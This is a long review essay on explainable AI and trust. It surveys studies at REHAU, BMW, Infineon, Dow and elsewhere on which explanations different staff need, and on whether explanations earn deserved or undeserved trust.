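Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output and act on it within their existing routines. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics. In the factory, this would be like a planner asking whether to reorder tomorrow's jobs and being told the predictor's average error.

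The clinicians also learned about systems by experimenting with them, much as the professionals interviewed by Hoffman and colleagues did. They largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet said they had little legal or organisational support when an AI system was uncertain or wrong. Clinicians who don't ask about a system's internal workings may therefore be relying on someone else to check them, with little help if that check fails. The reanalysis uses the same 16 interviews as the original study, so it adds a new interpretation but no new data. It also draws on theories that treat knowledge as a product of its social setting, so its conclusion that needs depend on role and context is less surprising.

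The factors clinicians say they rely on may differ from those that affect their judgement. *Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez), based on six interviews and 41 questionnaires, found that healthcare professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as grounds for trust, though they consistently demanded explanations. But when 275 Spanish professionals rated imaginary clinical systems in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), explainability affected their ratings about six times as much as stated accuracy did. The studies used different people and methods, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a hospital that based its explanations on a ranking exercise might design them differently if it observed how staff responded to particular systems.

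### Who asks for internals, and when

The clearest evidence about roles comes from an earlier factory study. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) drew up seven questions to find out which explanations a workplace needs in *Assessing model requirements for explainable AI*. Three apply to any machine-learning model and cover how much explanation each type of stakeholder asks for, how people within a type differ, and what they want to know about training. The other four apply to models made of if-then rules and cover how many rules are too many, how complicated a rule's conditions may be, how complicated its conclusions may be, and whether anyone needs to know why the boundary between rules lies where it does.

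The researchers tried the questions at REHAU, a chemical company that was planning an assistant for its machine operators. In their main example, a model would recommend settings for an extruder, a machine that melts plastic and forces it into shape. After a pilot interview with the director responsible for factory automation, they interviewed a process engineer, a head of plant optimisation and two data specialists.

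| Role | Explanation the role would want | Interest in the model itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Two or three sentences, on request, without formulas | At most the few rules behind the current suggestion |
| Team leader | Text, with graphs that help to improve production | Similar to operators, in more depth |
| Production manager | Overall performance and the reasons for errors | Little interest in individual predictions |
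| Process engineer | Varied tools for detailed analysis, especially after a failure | The whole model, with no more than 15 to 20 rules for the extruder |
| Data scientist | Detailed analysis, including formulas | The model and its training data, though a well-tested black box could be acceptable |

The director had expected only data scientists to study the whole model, but the interviews showed that process engineers wanted to as well. The engineers hoped the model had learned relationships in the manufacturing process that nobody had yet measured, so they wanted to see its internals partly to learn about the extruder. An explanation based on the plant's goals could not teach them this. Data scientists were willing to give up some transparency for better performance, provided they could test the model rigorously.

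The interviewees agreed that nobody on the factory floor needed to know how training had arrived at the rules. This seems to conflict with the 11 planners' interest in how their optimiser searches, but the difference is probably due to the systems. At REHAU, the search for good rules would be finished before an operator saw a recommendation, and engineers could test the result. The planners' optimiser starts a new search for every schedule, so that search's progress is relevant to whether today's schedule is any good.

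Four people answered for all five roles. None was working as an operator, although two had started as operators. They sometimes disagreed. One thought operators would trust the assistant more if they knew which production lines its data came from, and another thought operators wouldn't ask as long as the predictions were right. The table therefore mostly shows what experienced colleagues think each role wants.

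Even so, its findings fit the main pattern in the other studies. People ask how a model works when they have to repair it, improve it, learn from it or vouch for it to others. Those who only have to act on a recommendation more often ask about its consequences, its reliability and why they should prefer it to their own choice. The planners are a partial exception, since most of them also wanted the algorithms described, though probably not every day.

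The need for an explanation also depends on the situation. Supervisors at the car factory had little use for one when the agent agreed with them. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* linked the need for explanation to the complexity of the case. One nurse thought a system that assigns patients to beds needs less explanation than one that helps diagnose pneumonia. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations most. Interviewees at REHAU agreed that newcomers often need more explanation, but added that very experienced people may want more depth before they accept that a model has found something they missed. Job title and experience are therefore poor grounds for denying anyone the technical detail.

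None of these studies tested whether people did a real job worse without access to a model's internals, so they are better evidence of what people ask for than of what they need. For the invented planner, a reasonable starting point would be a short on-screen comparison of the schedules, with a link to a description of the method and a full log for the engineers. The planner would probably first notice the Friday rule as a run of warnings about orders whose parts had already arrived. The planner would then need the feature chart or an engineer who will look at it, and a screen that lists only the plant's priorities doesn't provide either.

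## How explanations are built for factory staff

A comparison on the planner's screen with a log behind it is only a rough design. To build it, the plant first has to work out who will use the system and what each of those people must decide. It can then choose what an explanation should contain and how to present it, and it should test the result with those same people. The car maker BMW has gone through all these steps, although for an after-sales decision rather than on a production line.

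### BMW's goodwill payments

When a car breaks down after its warranty has run out, BMW may still pay some or all of the repair bill to keep the customer loyal. A dealer requests this "goodwill" payment, and BMW chooses a share of the cost from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten. Of 688,879 past requests, a rule-based program settled about half, and the other 339,391 went to human assessors. Developers trained a model on the assessors' past decisions so that it could recommend a percentage to them. The model reproduced those decisions accurately, but it was a black box, and the staff who would have to use or approve it were reluctant to rely on it.

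*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team that included BMW staff added explanations to this model in six phases:

1. Identify the people involved and group them.
2. Find out which kind of explanation suits each group.
3. Design ways to present it.
4. Build it into the existing software.
5. Test whether the explanations are technically sound.
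6. Ask the same groups whether the explanations work for them.

The team identified six roles and sorted them into three groups. Assessors are the model's users, and IT specialists are its builders. The third group, called "model breakers", checks that the model serves the business. It contains business specialists at headquarters, their counterparts in national sales companies, internal auditors, and managers responsible for quality control. Haas and colleagues admit that this group is too mixed and that they should have divided it further.

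Assessors judge each request independently of the model, so they need an explanation mainly when their judgement differs from the model's. They then have to decide whether to change their original judgement, and for that they need to know what the model's figure was based on.

To choose the content, the team described four kinds of explanation in plain language to 16 users, 12 builders and eight breakers, and asked how useful each would be. The four were rules, counterfactuals, feature importance (a ranking of inputs by their attributions) and prototypes, which are typical past cases. People rated all four as useful, with only small differences. Feature importance scored slightly higher than the rest, with more support from builders and breakers than from assessors. Haas and colleagues suspect that many respondents didn't fully understand how the methods differed, because the survey described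 them only in text.

The answers still showed that some of the team's guesses were wrong. The team had expected people to favour rules because the existing program used them, but they didn't, probably because that program had grown so complicated over the years. The team had also expected breakers to want an overview of the whole model, but they preferred to examine individual cases.

The team then designed four ways to present the same SHAP values.

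| Design | What the reader sees |
| --- | --- |
| Plain text | The features that raised the recommendation most, those that lowered it most, and the recommendation |
| Text with decision logic | Points for and against the dealer's request, with the recommended percentage compared with the requested one |
| Force plot | Coloured arrows that push the recommendation up or down from the model's average |
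| Decision plot with text | Features described in order of importance, beside a line that shows how each one moves the recommendation |

In an invented example, the text with decision logic might show the assessor that the dealer asked for 80 per cent and the model recommends 50. It would also list regular servicing and low mileage as supporting the request, and the car's age as counting against it.

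Before asking which design people preferred, the team tested the SHAP values. In 100 requests, it made small changes that should hardly matter, such as altering the car's age by one month. The two or three most important features usually stayed the same, but the order of the top five changed in about half the requests, which is a reason to keep the list short. The team also replaced features with random values, starting with the most important. The model's error rose sharply with the first replacement, then kept rising before levelling off, which suggests that the rankings are broadly faithful. However, Haas and colleagues don't report what happens when features are replaced in random order, the comparison that showed the heatmaps of semiconductor wafers were useless.

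Eleven users, six builders and six breakers then compared the designs. Users clearly preferred the text with decision logic. Judging from the published confidence intervals, it received nearly two-thirds of users' votes, roughly a third of builders' and breakers' votes combined, and about half of all votes. Haas and colleagues report no significant favourite in either of the two smaller groups. All three groups agreed that the explanations increased their trust in the system, but nobody measured whether assessors made better decisions.

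The winning design is tailored to the assessor because it starts from the figure the assessor has to accept or change, but its content is still feature attribution. BMW pays goodwill to keep its customers, yet none of the designs mentions loyalty. Adding it could have been misleading, because the model learned to imitate assessors, not to predict which payments bring customers back. "We recommend 50 per cent to keep this customer" would describe BMW's purpose rather than how the model calculated the figure.

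The surveys also left out dealers and car owners. The team thought counterfactuals might suit them because they could learn how to change a request to get the largest payment, though BMW may not want that.

### Two kinds of engineer at a chip maker

General advice about factories tends to divide people by rank. The trustworthy AI section of *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) suggests intuitive visualisations for floor operators and summaries tied to strategic targets for managers. *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, 2026) reports differences between engineers at the chip maker Infineon whose job titles differ by one word.

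Mević and Krivić's study concerns virtual metrology, in which a model predicts a product's properties, such as the thickness of a thin film, from the machine's sensor data. This can reduce the need for expensive physical measurements. They interviewed two unit process engineers and two unit process development engineers for about 15 minutes each.

| | Unit process engineers | Unit process development engineers |
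| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Keep daily production reliable | Develop new processes and recipes |
| Main question | What is wrong now, and where should I look? | How does the system reason, and can I trust it in unusual cases? |
| Information wanted | Whether inputs are within limits; whether the system has noticed maintenance or a change of product | How the algorithm works in outline; how confident it is; what happens if a setting changes |
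| Grounds for trust | Regular validation, and alerts when the system needs checking | A long record of good predictions alongside existing procedures |

Mević and Krivić conclude that current methods such as SHAP don't meet these needs, partly because none of the engineers asked for attribution scores. But they don't report showing the engineers any explanations. The published questions were general, such as whether the engineers would like to know how AI systems make decisions, and AI played almost no part in their daily work. Engineers who have never used a SHAP chart are unlikely to ask for one. The interviews are a good source of questions that an explanation should answer, but they don't establish which methods fail to answer them. With two people in each role, some of the differences between roles may come from the individuals interviewed.

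### Prototypes for process operators

The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, reports that power-plant operators who did see feature importance rated it the most helpful part of their screen. They thought it would help them direct a colleague to the source of a fault, which is close to what Infineon's process engineers wanted. The guidebook covers industries such as mining, paper and power generation, where production often runs around the clock, and is based on a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025.

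The guidebook recommends a cycle of studying people at work, building a prototype, testing it with them and revising it. To decide what an explanation should contain, it advises teams to write each need as a question a user might ask. "Has this happened before?" calls for similar past cases, and "How certain is the forecast?" calls for a range. Teams should also connect the questions to stages of the process. In a pulp mill, operators may wait several hours to see the effect of an adjustment, so an explanation based only on current readings could miss the cause.

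| Prototype | What users saw | How they reacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts for flotation, a process in mining | An uncertainty band, sensor trends, similar past periods and a choice of models | Sensor trends were more useful than the list of models; not everyone understood the uncertainty band; past trends drawn over current ones could confuse |
| Fault detection in a power plant | Feature importance, the signal's expected course, similar past faults and related alarms | Past faults were especially useful with logbook entries that suggested solutions; the AI should raise alerts and leave decisions to operators |
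| Inspection of electronics | A heatmap of the defect and a picture of a compliant part | The picture of a good part was very helpful; users wanted more interaction |

The guidebook doesn't give the number of participants behind these reactions, most of which are opinions. An experiment at Siemens, by contrast, measured inspectors' decisions. Opinions can still expose specific faults in a design. For example, Infineon's development engineers asked for confidence measures, but some operators learned nothing from the uncertainty band displayed in the mining prototype.

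The EXPLAIN Project also found that operators think in terms of causes, while feature importance often reflects correlations. If a pump's temperature ranks as the most important feature, an operator may try to cool the pump when a blocked pipe is causing the heat. Operators also often don't separate a prediction from its explanation as designers do, so a poor explanation may make them distrust a good forecast.

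### Finding out which goals to cite

None of these prototypes explains a trade-off. To explain a schedule by the plant's goals, developers need to know what those goals are and how much each one counts.

Sometimes the software already has explanations built in. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) describes a scheduler that shows operators a trace of each decision: which earlier task a job had to wait for, how much slack it used up and how much time remains before the deadline. By default, the scheduler gives an hour's delay the same weight for every job. A plant that wants to prioritize a batch of vaccines has to enter a higher weight, so the priority becomes an explicit number that people can question.

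Often, nobody has written down the weights. The 11 planners wanted ratings on the relevant objectives, but somebody has to list those objectives first, and the simplest way is to ask planners. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, began by interviewing a planner at the chemical company Dow. The objectives were fairly easy to list, but it remained unclear how planners balanced conflicting ones.

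The researchers therefore inferred the balance from past plans, using inverse optimisation. An ordinary optimiser searches for the best plan given a set of weights, whereas inverse optimisation takes plans that experts chose and searches for weights that would make those plans the best, or nearly so.

Suppose the planner at the invented factory once chose schedule A over schedule B, accepting four extra late hours to avoid three changeovers. If each changeover carries a penalty of 5 points, that choice makes sense only if the penalty for a late hour is at most 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 points. On another day, the planner accepted two extra changeovers to avoid four late hours, which makes sense only if the penalty for a late hour is at least 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 points. Together, the choices put the planner's penalty for a late hour between 2.5 and 3.75 points, far below the plant's official 10.

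Dow's problem was much larger. The plant makes eight products on one production unit, always in the same order, and planners decide how long to run each product. Dixit and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote down the limits that every plan must respect, such as storage capacity and the shortest permitted run.
2. They listed seven possible objectives. One was the cost of holding stock. Four were penalties for stock above or below its target range, at the start or end of a run. The other two were penalties for production cycles of unusual length and for gaps in production.
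3. They assumed that planners try to minimise a weighted total, Σ *α*<sub>k</sub>*ρ*<sub>k</sub>*C*<sub>k</sub>. Here *C*<sub>k</sub> measures how badly a plan does on objective *k*, *ρ*<sub>k</sub> puts the objectives on a comparable scale, and *α*<sub>k</sub> is the unknown weight.
4. They took a trial set of weights and, for each of 50 past plans, had an optimiser search for a rival plan with a lower total. A much better rival means that the weights don't fit what the planner did.
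5. They chose new weights that made the planners' own plans look as good as possible beside all the rivals found so far, then searched for rivals again. This continued until the weights settled or for at most 20 rounds.
6. They tested the weights on 20 other past plans, and repeated the whole exercise with different random divisions of the 70 plans.
7. They turned the weights into statements about planners' priorities and asked an expert planner whether the statements were true.

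Step 5 allows for planners not being perfectly consistent. If *ε*<sub>i</sub> is the amount by which past plan *i* scores worse than its best rival, the method minimises the sum of the *ε*<sub>i</sub>, plus a small penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.

The cost of holding stock was the only cost that Dow could easily measure. A model that minimised only this cost predicted far less stock than planners kept. A model with all seven objectives predicted more accurately and gave holding cost a weight of zero. The expert confirmed that planners never calculate this cost when they plan. They try to keep stock within its target ranges, and worry more about having too little than too much.

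The expert accepted nine of the 11 statements. One of the other two, that planners carefully balance production gaps against stock levels, was rejected because planners hardly ever stop the plant on purpose. The past plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for reasons outside the model, and the method treated them as choices. An explanation based on those weights might have justified a stoppage to operators as a worthwhile way to avoid excess stock.

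The other rejected statement was that planners pay more attention to stock at the end of a run than at the start. When Dixit and colleagues let the weights change over the course of a plan, the order reversed and matched the expert's view. Under the new weights, avoiding low stock mattered most early in the plan, when customers had placed firm orders. Regular cycles mattered more later, when demand was only a forecast, so a single sentence about "our priorities" would be wrong for part of the plan.

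The study shows that 50 plans can be enough to recover useful information about priorities, at least when the limits on a plan are well known. But only one expert judged the statements, and agreeing with a ready-made statement is easier than volunteering it. The plans came from several planners, whom the method treats as one person, so the weights may describe a compromise that matches none of their priorities. Some weights are also ambiguous. For example, a heavy penalty for running short of one product could mean that its customers are important, or that the plant keeps underestimating demand for it. Because the weights are inferred from past plans, they also reflect habits that the plant may want to change. Someone therefore has to decide whether the planner's 3 or the official 10 is wrong before the factory cites the 3 instead.

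### From SHAP values to text for different readers

Language models can now turn one technical result into several texts. *Who Are You Explaining To?*, published in August 2026, describes XstrAI, a system that turns SHAP values into separate written explanations for clinicians, patients and data scientists. Its developers tested it on predictions of diabetes and stroke, not in a factory, but a plant could use the same approach.

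XstrAI starts with a fixed record of the case, which contains the prediction, the input values, their SHAP values, the meaning of each input and a list of claims that the text must not make. Every version draws on the same record. One language model, the Framer, plans the text for a particular audience, including its order, tone and warnings. Another, the Narrator, writes it. A third, the Reviewer, then checks five things:

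- whether everything in the text comes from the record
- whether the text preserves the direction and relative size of each input's effect
- whether it describes the model's behaviour without presenting it as a diagnosis or a cause
- whether it avoids advice on treatment or lifestyle
- whether the language suits the audience

If a text fails, the Reviewer sends it back to the Framer, the Narrator or both, at most twice. In one case, a draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction. Both had negative SHAP values, which means they lowered the prediction. The Reviewer gave the draft 2 out of 5 and told the Narrator to separate the inputs that raised the prediction from those that lowered it.

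The developers measured accuracy by having another language model extract the claims from each finished text, then comparing those claims with the record. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The table also includes a simpler method, in which one language model received the record and a description of the reader in a single prompt.

| Text | Input values | Direction of effect | Order of importance |
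| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XstrAI, for clinicians | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI, for data scientists | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| XstrAI, for patients | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| Single prompt (Qwen model), for patients | 0.782 | 0.992 | 0.961 |
| Single prompt (Gemma model), for patients | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.891 |

The texts for clinicians and data scientists were almost perfectly accurate. Some of the low scores for the patient texts came from deliberate design choices. XstrAI leaves out the raw values and puts inputs that a patient can change, such as body mass index, before those they can't, such as age. These choices don't explain the score of 0.698 for direction. Some texts may have left the direction vague instead of reversing it, but the single prompts did much better without any reviewer. In a factory, a mistake of this kind could lead an operator to shorten a queue that had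 nothing to do with the warning. The record stores the direction as a plus or minus sign, so a plant could require the text to state it in a fixed form and check it with ordinary software.

Texts can also be popular without being accurate. Three other language models ranked explanations from 14 system variants, placing XstrAI first for patients and clinicians and third for data scientists, behind the two single prompts written for that audience. Fifteen people rated XstrAI's texts, five for each audience, with laypeople standing in for patients. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave the texts 4.7 for being understandable and 4.1 for increasing their trust, while laypeople gave them 4.2 and 3.0. The raters saw no competing texts, so their ratings don't show whether the extra stages were worth the added work.

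Similar tools for factories are at an earlier stage. *From Theory to Practice* (Pfeiffer, Rombach and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that lets production planners question a forecast such as "8.2h ± 1.1h" for a cutting job. A language model retrieves stored explanations that match the question and helps the planner test other scenarios. Early experiments suggested that such conversations increase experts' trust, though reliability under the time pressure of real production remained a problem. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a scenario in which a planner asks for a new plan in plain words after a storm closes a plant. If the language model also writes the underlying mathematical model, someone has to check that it includes every important constraint, because a fluent explanation of the resulting plan would not reveal an omission. Suitable tools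 for this check were still lacking.

### What it costs to build and maintain

At the start, these projects often need people's time more than anything else. The EXPLAIN Project found it hard to recruit experienced operators, who may be too busy running a plant to test a prototype. At BMW, 36 people answered the first survey and 23 answered the second. Old software adds to the work. According to *APEX* (2026), which presents a general model for production scheduling, adapting a planning system to a particular plant can require data integration, custom models and continuing help from specialists. Explaining the schedules takes further work.

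Computing time is usually a smaller problem. BMW's system needed 25 seconds on average to calculate an explanation, which didn't matter because it worked in the background while requests waited for an assessor. A control-room operator facing an alarm couldn't wait that long. Dow's simplest set of inferred weights took about 13 minutes to calculate. Separate weights for every product and part of the plan took almost 17 hours, though planners don't have to repeat the calculation for each new plan.

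The system needs maintenance for as long as it is in use. Pfeiffer and colleagues report that irregular factory data requires constant cleaning and updates, and Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring models for changes that make them less accurate. When developers retrain a model, they have to test its explanations again, because a list of features that was faithful to the old version may not be faithful to the new one. The EXPLAIN guidebook advises companies to consider whether ordinary rules or statistics would be enough. For the invented factory's late-order predictor, a short decision tree would save much of this work.

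The goals used in explanations also need to be kept up to date. If the operations director lowers the penalty for a late hour from 10 points to 6, an explanation will show the new figure only if it is taken from the optimiser's settings rather than typed into a template. Other priorities are never entered in the settings. If a customer relaxes a deadline over the phone and the planner has nowhere to enter the change, the next explanation will still use the old deadline to justify three extra changeovers.

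## Do these explanations raise trust, and is the trust deserved?

Higher trust is a poor goal by itself, because an explanation can raise trust even when the system doesn't deserve it. For example, the planner might accept schedule B more confidently because the explanation cites a deadline that the customer has since relaxed.

Suppose the factory tests an explanation on two versions of its late-order predictor, a sound one and one that follows the Friday rule. If planners' trust rises by a point for both, they have become more confident but no better at telling the two apart. A good explanation would widen the gap in trust, either by raising trust in the sound version or lowering it in the faulty one. If it only lowered trust in the faulty version, the average trust score would fall, and anyone who looked only at the average would think the explanation had failed.

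### A weak link across 90 studies

The broadest evidence comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Atf and Lewis found a correlation of 0.194 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They call this figure "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but on the scale they use, anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.

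Squaring the correlation shows that just under 4 per cent of the variation in trust goes along with explainability. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of people in the half with the more explainable systems would have above-average trust, compared with 44 per cent in the other half.

Results also vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results is real rather than due to chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation ranges from roughly zero in some settings to nearly 0.4 in others, so it is unsurprising that some experiments find no effect. In Winikoff's test of robot explanations, for example, neither the full nor the contrastive version produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

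A correlation doesn't establish that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may rate its explanations more generously, and developers who put effort into explanations may also build better systems. The pooled figure also can't show which kind of explanation works best. Atf and Lewis count 30 studies that used methods such as SHAP and 25 that used readable models, but they report one correlation for all the studies, with no separate result for explanations that cite goals or institutions.

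The figure also mixes deserved and undeserved trust. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", in which a company instils trust by showing people selected information, from "trust empowerment", in which it gives them everything relevant and lets them decide. Their definition of trust includes trust produced in either way. They conclude that designers would do better to make systems more trustworthy than to try to manipulate how people feel about them. They also quote Rudin and colleagues, who point out that readable models can create distrust because they let people work out whether to trust them.

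### Trust in accurate and inaccurate systems

To find out whether explanations cause well-placed trust, researchers have to vary both the explanation and the quality of the system. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) did this with a loan-approval game. Participants took advice from two models, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent. Each person received the same kind of explanation from both.

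| What participants received | Average trust, out of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| No explanation | 2.98 |
| Basic: which features mattered most | 3.51 |
| Contextual: a more detailed account | 3.87 |
| Interactive: answers to the user's own questions, including "what if" | 4.22 |

Only 15 people took part, fewer than four for each kind of explanation, so one or two generous raters could have changed the order, even though the steps look regular. The averages also combine the good model with the bad one, so they don't show whether any explanation helped people distinguish them. Sunny observed that participants accepted the less accurate model more readily if they could follow its reasoning or challenge it, which suggests that some explanations made the two models harder to distinguish. The game recorded what participants decided, but the published results cover only their questionnaires.

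A larger experiment measured both attitudes and behaviour. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to judge six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV, saw an algorithm's suitability rating from 0 to 100 per cent, and then gave their own. The algorithm's ratings were accurate for three applicants, meaning that they matched the judgement of graduate students in a pilot study, and 40 per cent too low for the other three.

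Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each of five features, such as final grade and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. The researchers drew these charts by hand and designed them to expose the errors. In one, the final grade counted strongly against an applicant whose CV showed an above-average grade, so participants could see that something was wrong by comparing the chart with the CV.

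The charts didn't have the intended effect. On a questionnaire, participants reported less trust in the algorithm when it was inaccurate (2.53 out of 5) than when it was accurate (2.97), and seeing a chart barely changed these scores. But when the algorithm was wrong, people who saw a chart gave ratings closer to its incorrect ones than people who saw no chart, a harm that the questionnaire alone would have missed. The charts had little effect on people's ratings when the algorithm was right.

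Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to work by making wrong ratings more surprising. After each applicant, participants reported whether the algorithm had given the value they expected. Wrong ratings surprised them more, and in the statistical analysis this surprise accounted for the entire drop in trust. It accounted for only part of the change in behaviour, possibly because of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have seen even when they doubt it. The charts did not make wrong ratings more surprising, but they did make participants feel that they understood the algorithm better, which may have discouraged them from checking.

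The harmful effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had noted in advance that explanations might persuade people instead of informing them. They tested one style of chart and one kind of error, in which the value was always too low. About 40 per cent of the participants had experience of selecting staff, and accounting for this didn't change the main results.

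An experiment on criminal sentencing was more encouraging. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, people estimated jail terms for 20 cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate model. Trust was significantly higher for the accurate one. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they did increase trust in the accurate model, which widened the gap between the two. The results may differ from those of Hunsicker and colleagues because 20 cases gave people more time to judge the adviser, while Hunsicker's participants saw only three accurate and three inaccurate ratings. The explanations also differed in style. Together, the two experiments suggest that a plant shouldn't assume an explanation that works well with a good model will also protect people from a bad one.

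### Accepting a court ruling that went against you

People affected by a decision often can't compare cases, because they experience only their own. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation.

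| Measure, on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These differences are much larger than the meta-analysis would suggest, and they appeared even though everyone had lost. The researchers attribute them mainly to a sense of respect. Among the measures of whether people felt the process was fair, respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. However, the three groups differed in what they read, not in how respectfully the court treated them, so the analysis can't rule out that trust made people feel respected. A fourth group given a courteous text with no information about the AI would have helped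 to separate the effect of respect from that of understanding.

The press release presents the lower intention to appeal as a sign that explanations can strengthen trust and legitimacy. Whether that trust is deserved depends on whether the ruling was right. If the court made a mistake, someone who drops an appeal after reading the explanation is worse off than someone who gets no explanation and appeals. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because participants imagined losing and had no way to tell whether they should have lost.

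Ljubiša Metikoš, interviewed in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in court* (2026), gives almost the opposite reason for explaining judicial AI. He says litigants need to understand it to contest decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar develop this argument in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025), where they hold that contesting a ruling is valuable because it can correct errors and because it respects the dignity of the person whose case it is. By this standard, an explanation of a faulty ruling should make people more likely to appeal. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a sound ruling and others a ruling with a mistake that the explanation reveals. Appeals should fall in the first group and rise in the second.

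### Explanations that add nothing

If an explanation can raise trust by signalling respect or effort, an empty one might do so too. Researchers call such explanations "placebic". Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested them in a chess lesson. Online workers practised puzzles based on two tactics, forks and pins, while a program recommended the best move. One group received only the recommendation, a second also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, with higher scores for faster solutions and fewer moves.

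| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% |

In the test, people who received useful explanations scored significantly higher than those who received empty ones. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the program or how well they thought it explained things, so a developer who had only surveyed users would have had no reason to prefer the useful explanations.

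The abstract goes further, stating that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of their quality. The results don't support this, since neither kind of explanation made people significantly more satisfied than no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference, since it had about 30 survey responses per group. It measured satisfaction rather than trust. For evidence on trust, Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study of a food recommendation app by Eiband and colleagues, in which empty explanations raised perceived trust about as much as real ones.

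An earlier experiment found that even unintelligible output can impress people. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, recruited 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. They watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three robots made exactly the same moves, and succeeded and failed in the same way, so none deserved more confidence than the others. They differed only in how they described what they were doing:

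- The first gave reasons in ordinary language, for example that it had to wait for a break between the boulders.
- The second stated its action, as in "I will stand still."
- The third displayed a column of unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were the program's estimates of the future reward from each available action. Someone who knew this could have worked out which action the program rated highest, but not why. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were, and only a few of the students guessed.

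The students found the robot that gave numbers harder to understand than the one that only stated its actions, but rated it as more intelligent. Many assumed that the numbers showed an algorithm at work, and some believed they could debug the robot with numbers they couldn't interpret. The people without AI training preferred the plain statements in every respect except intelligence. Some took the fact that they couldn't understand the numbers as evidence of a superior mind. Knowing more about AI therefore didn't stop people from treating numbers they didn't understand as a sign of intelligence, and may have given them an extra reason to do so.

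Despite their faith in numbers, both groups had more confidence in the robot that gave reasons than in the one that displayed numbers. The students also preferred the reasons to the plain statements. The reasons came from a separate language system, which Ehsan and colleagues had designed to produce what a person might say while making the same moves. This is a warning for supporters of goal-based explanation, because the purposeful-sounding reasons gave students more confidence in a robot that performed no better than the others. If the factory displays "We are protecting the customer's deadline" beside every schedule, planners may likewise become more confident in the schedule whether or not it protects the deadline.

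### Integrity, shared values and who made the system

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest why the mere presence of an explanation might persuade people. Offering one looks like an attempt to be open, and people may treat openness as evidence of integrity, one of the three grounds for trust that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identify. Hunsicker and colleagues couldn't test this in their experiment because they asked participants only about the algorithm's competence, but the idea fits the court study, in which people who received an explanation felt more respected.

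People sometimes trust a system because of who made it and pay little attention to how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Cech and Wagner in Vienna, where residents helped create a digital tool that showed the carbon footprint of their journeys. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the data, calculations and limitations, but it had little effect on their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. Knowing who built a tool is a reasonable clue to the makers' motives, but not to whether the calculations are right.

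The Vienna residents had worked with the tool's makers, but the participants in Kroeger and colleagues' advertising experiment had only a one-sentence reassurance that they couldn't check. To test whether a statement of integrity produces deserved trust, researchers would need to compare a system whose operator keeps its promises with one whose operator breaks them, and give users some evidence of which operator keeps them.

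Values can affect trust in a similar way. A planner who puts punctuality first may trust an optimiser more after reading that it does the same. The added trust would be deserved if the program's weights matched the statement and punctuality was the right priority that week. But if only people who already shared its priorities would trust the system, it would be of little use in settling a dispute between sales and maintenance.

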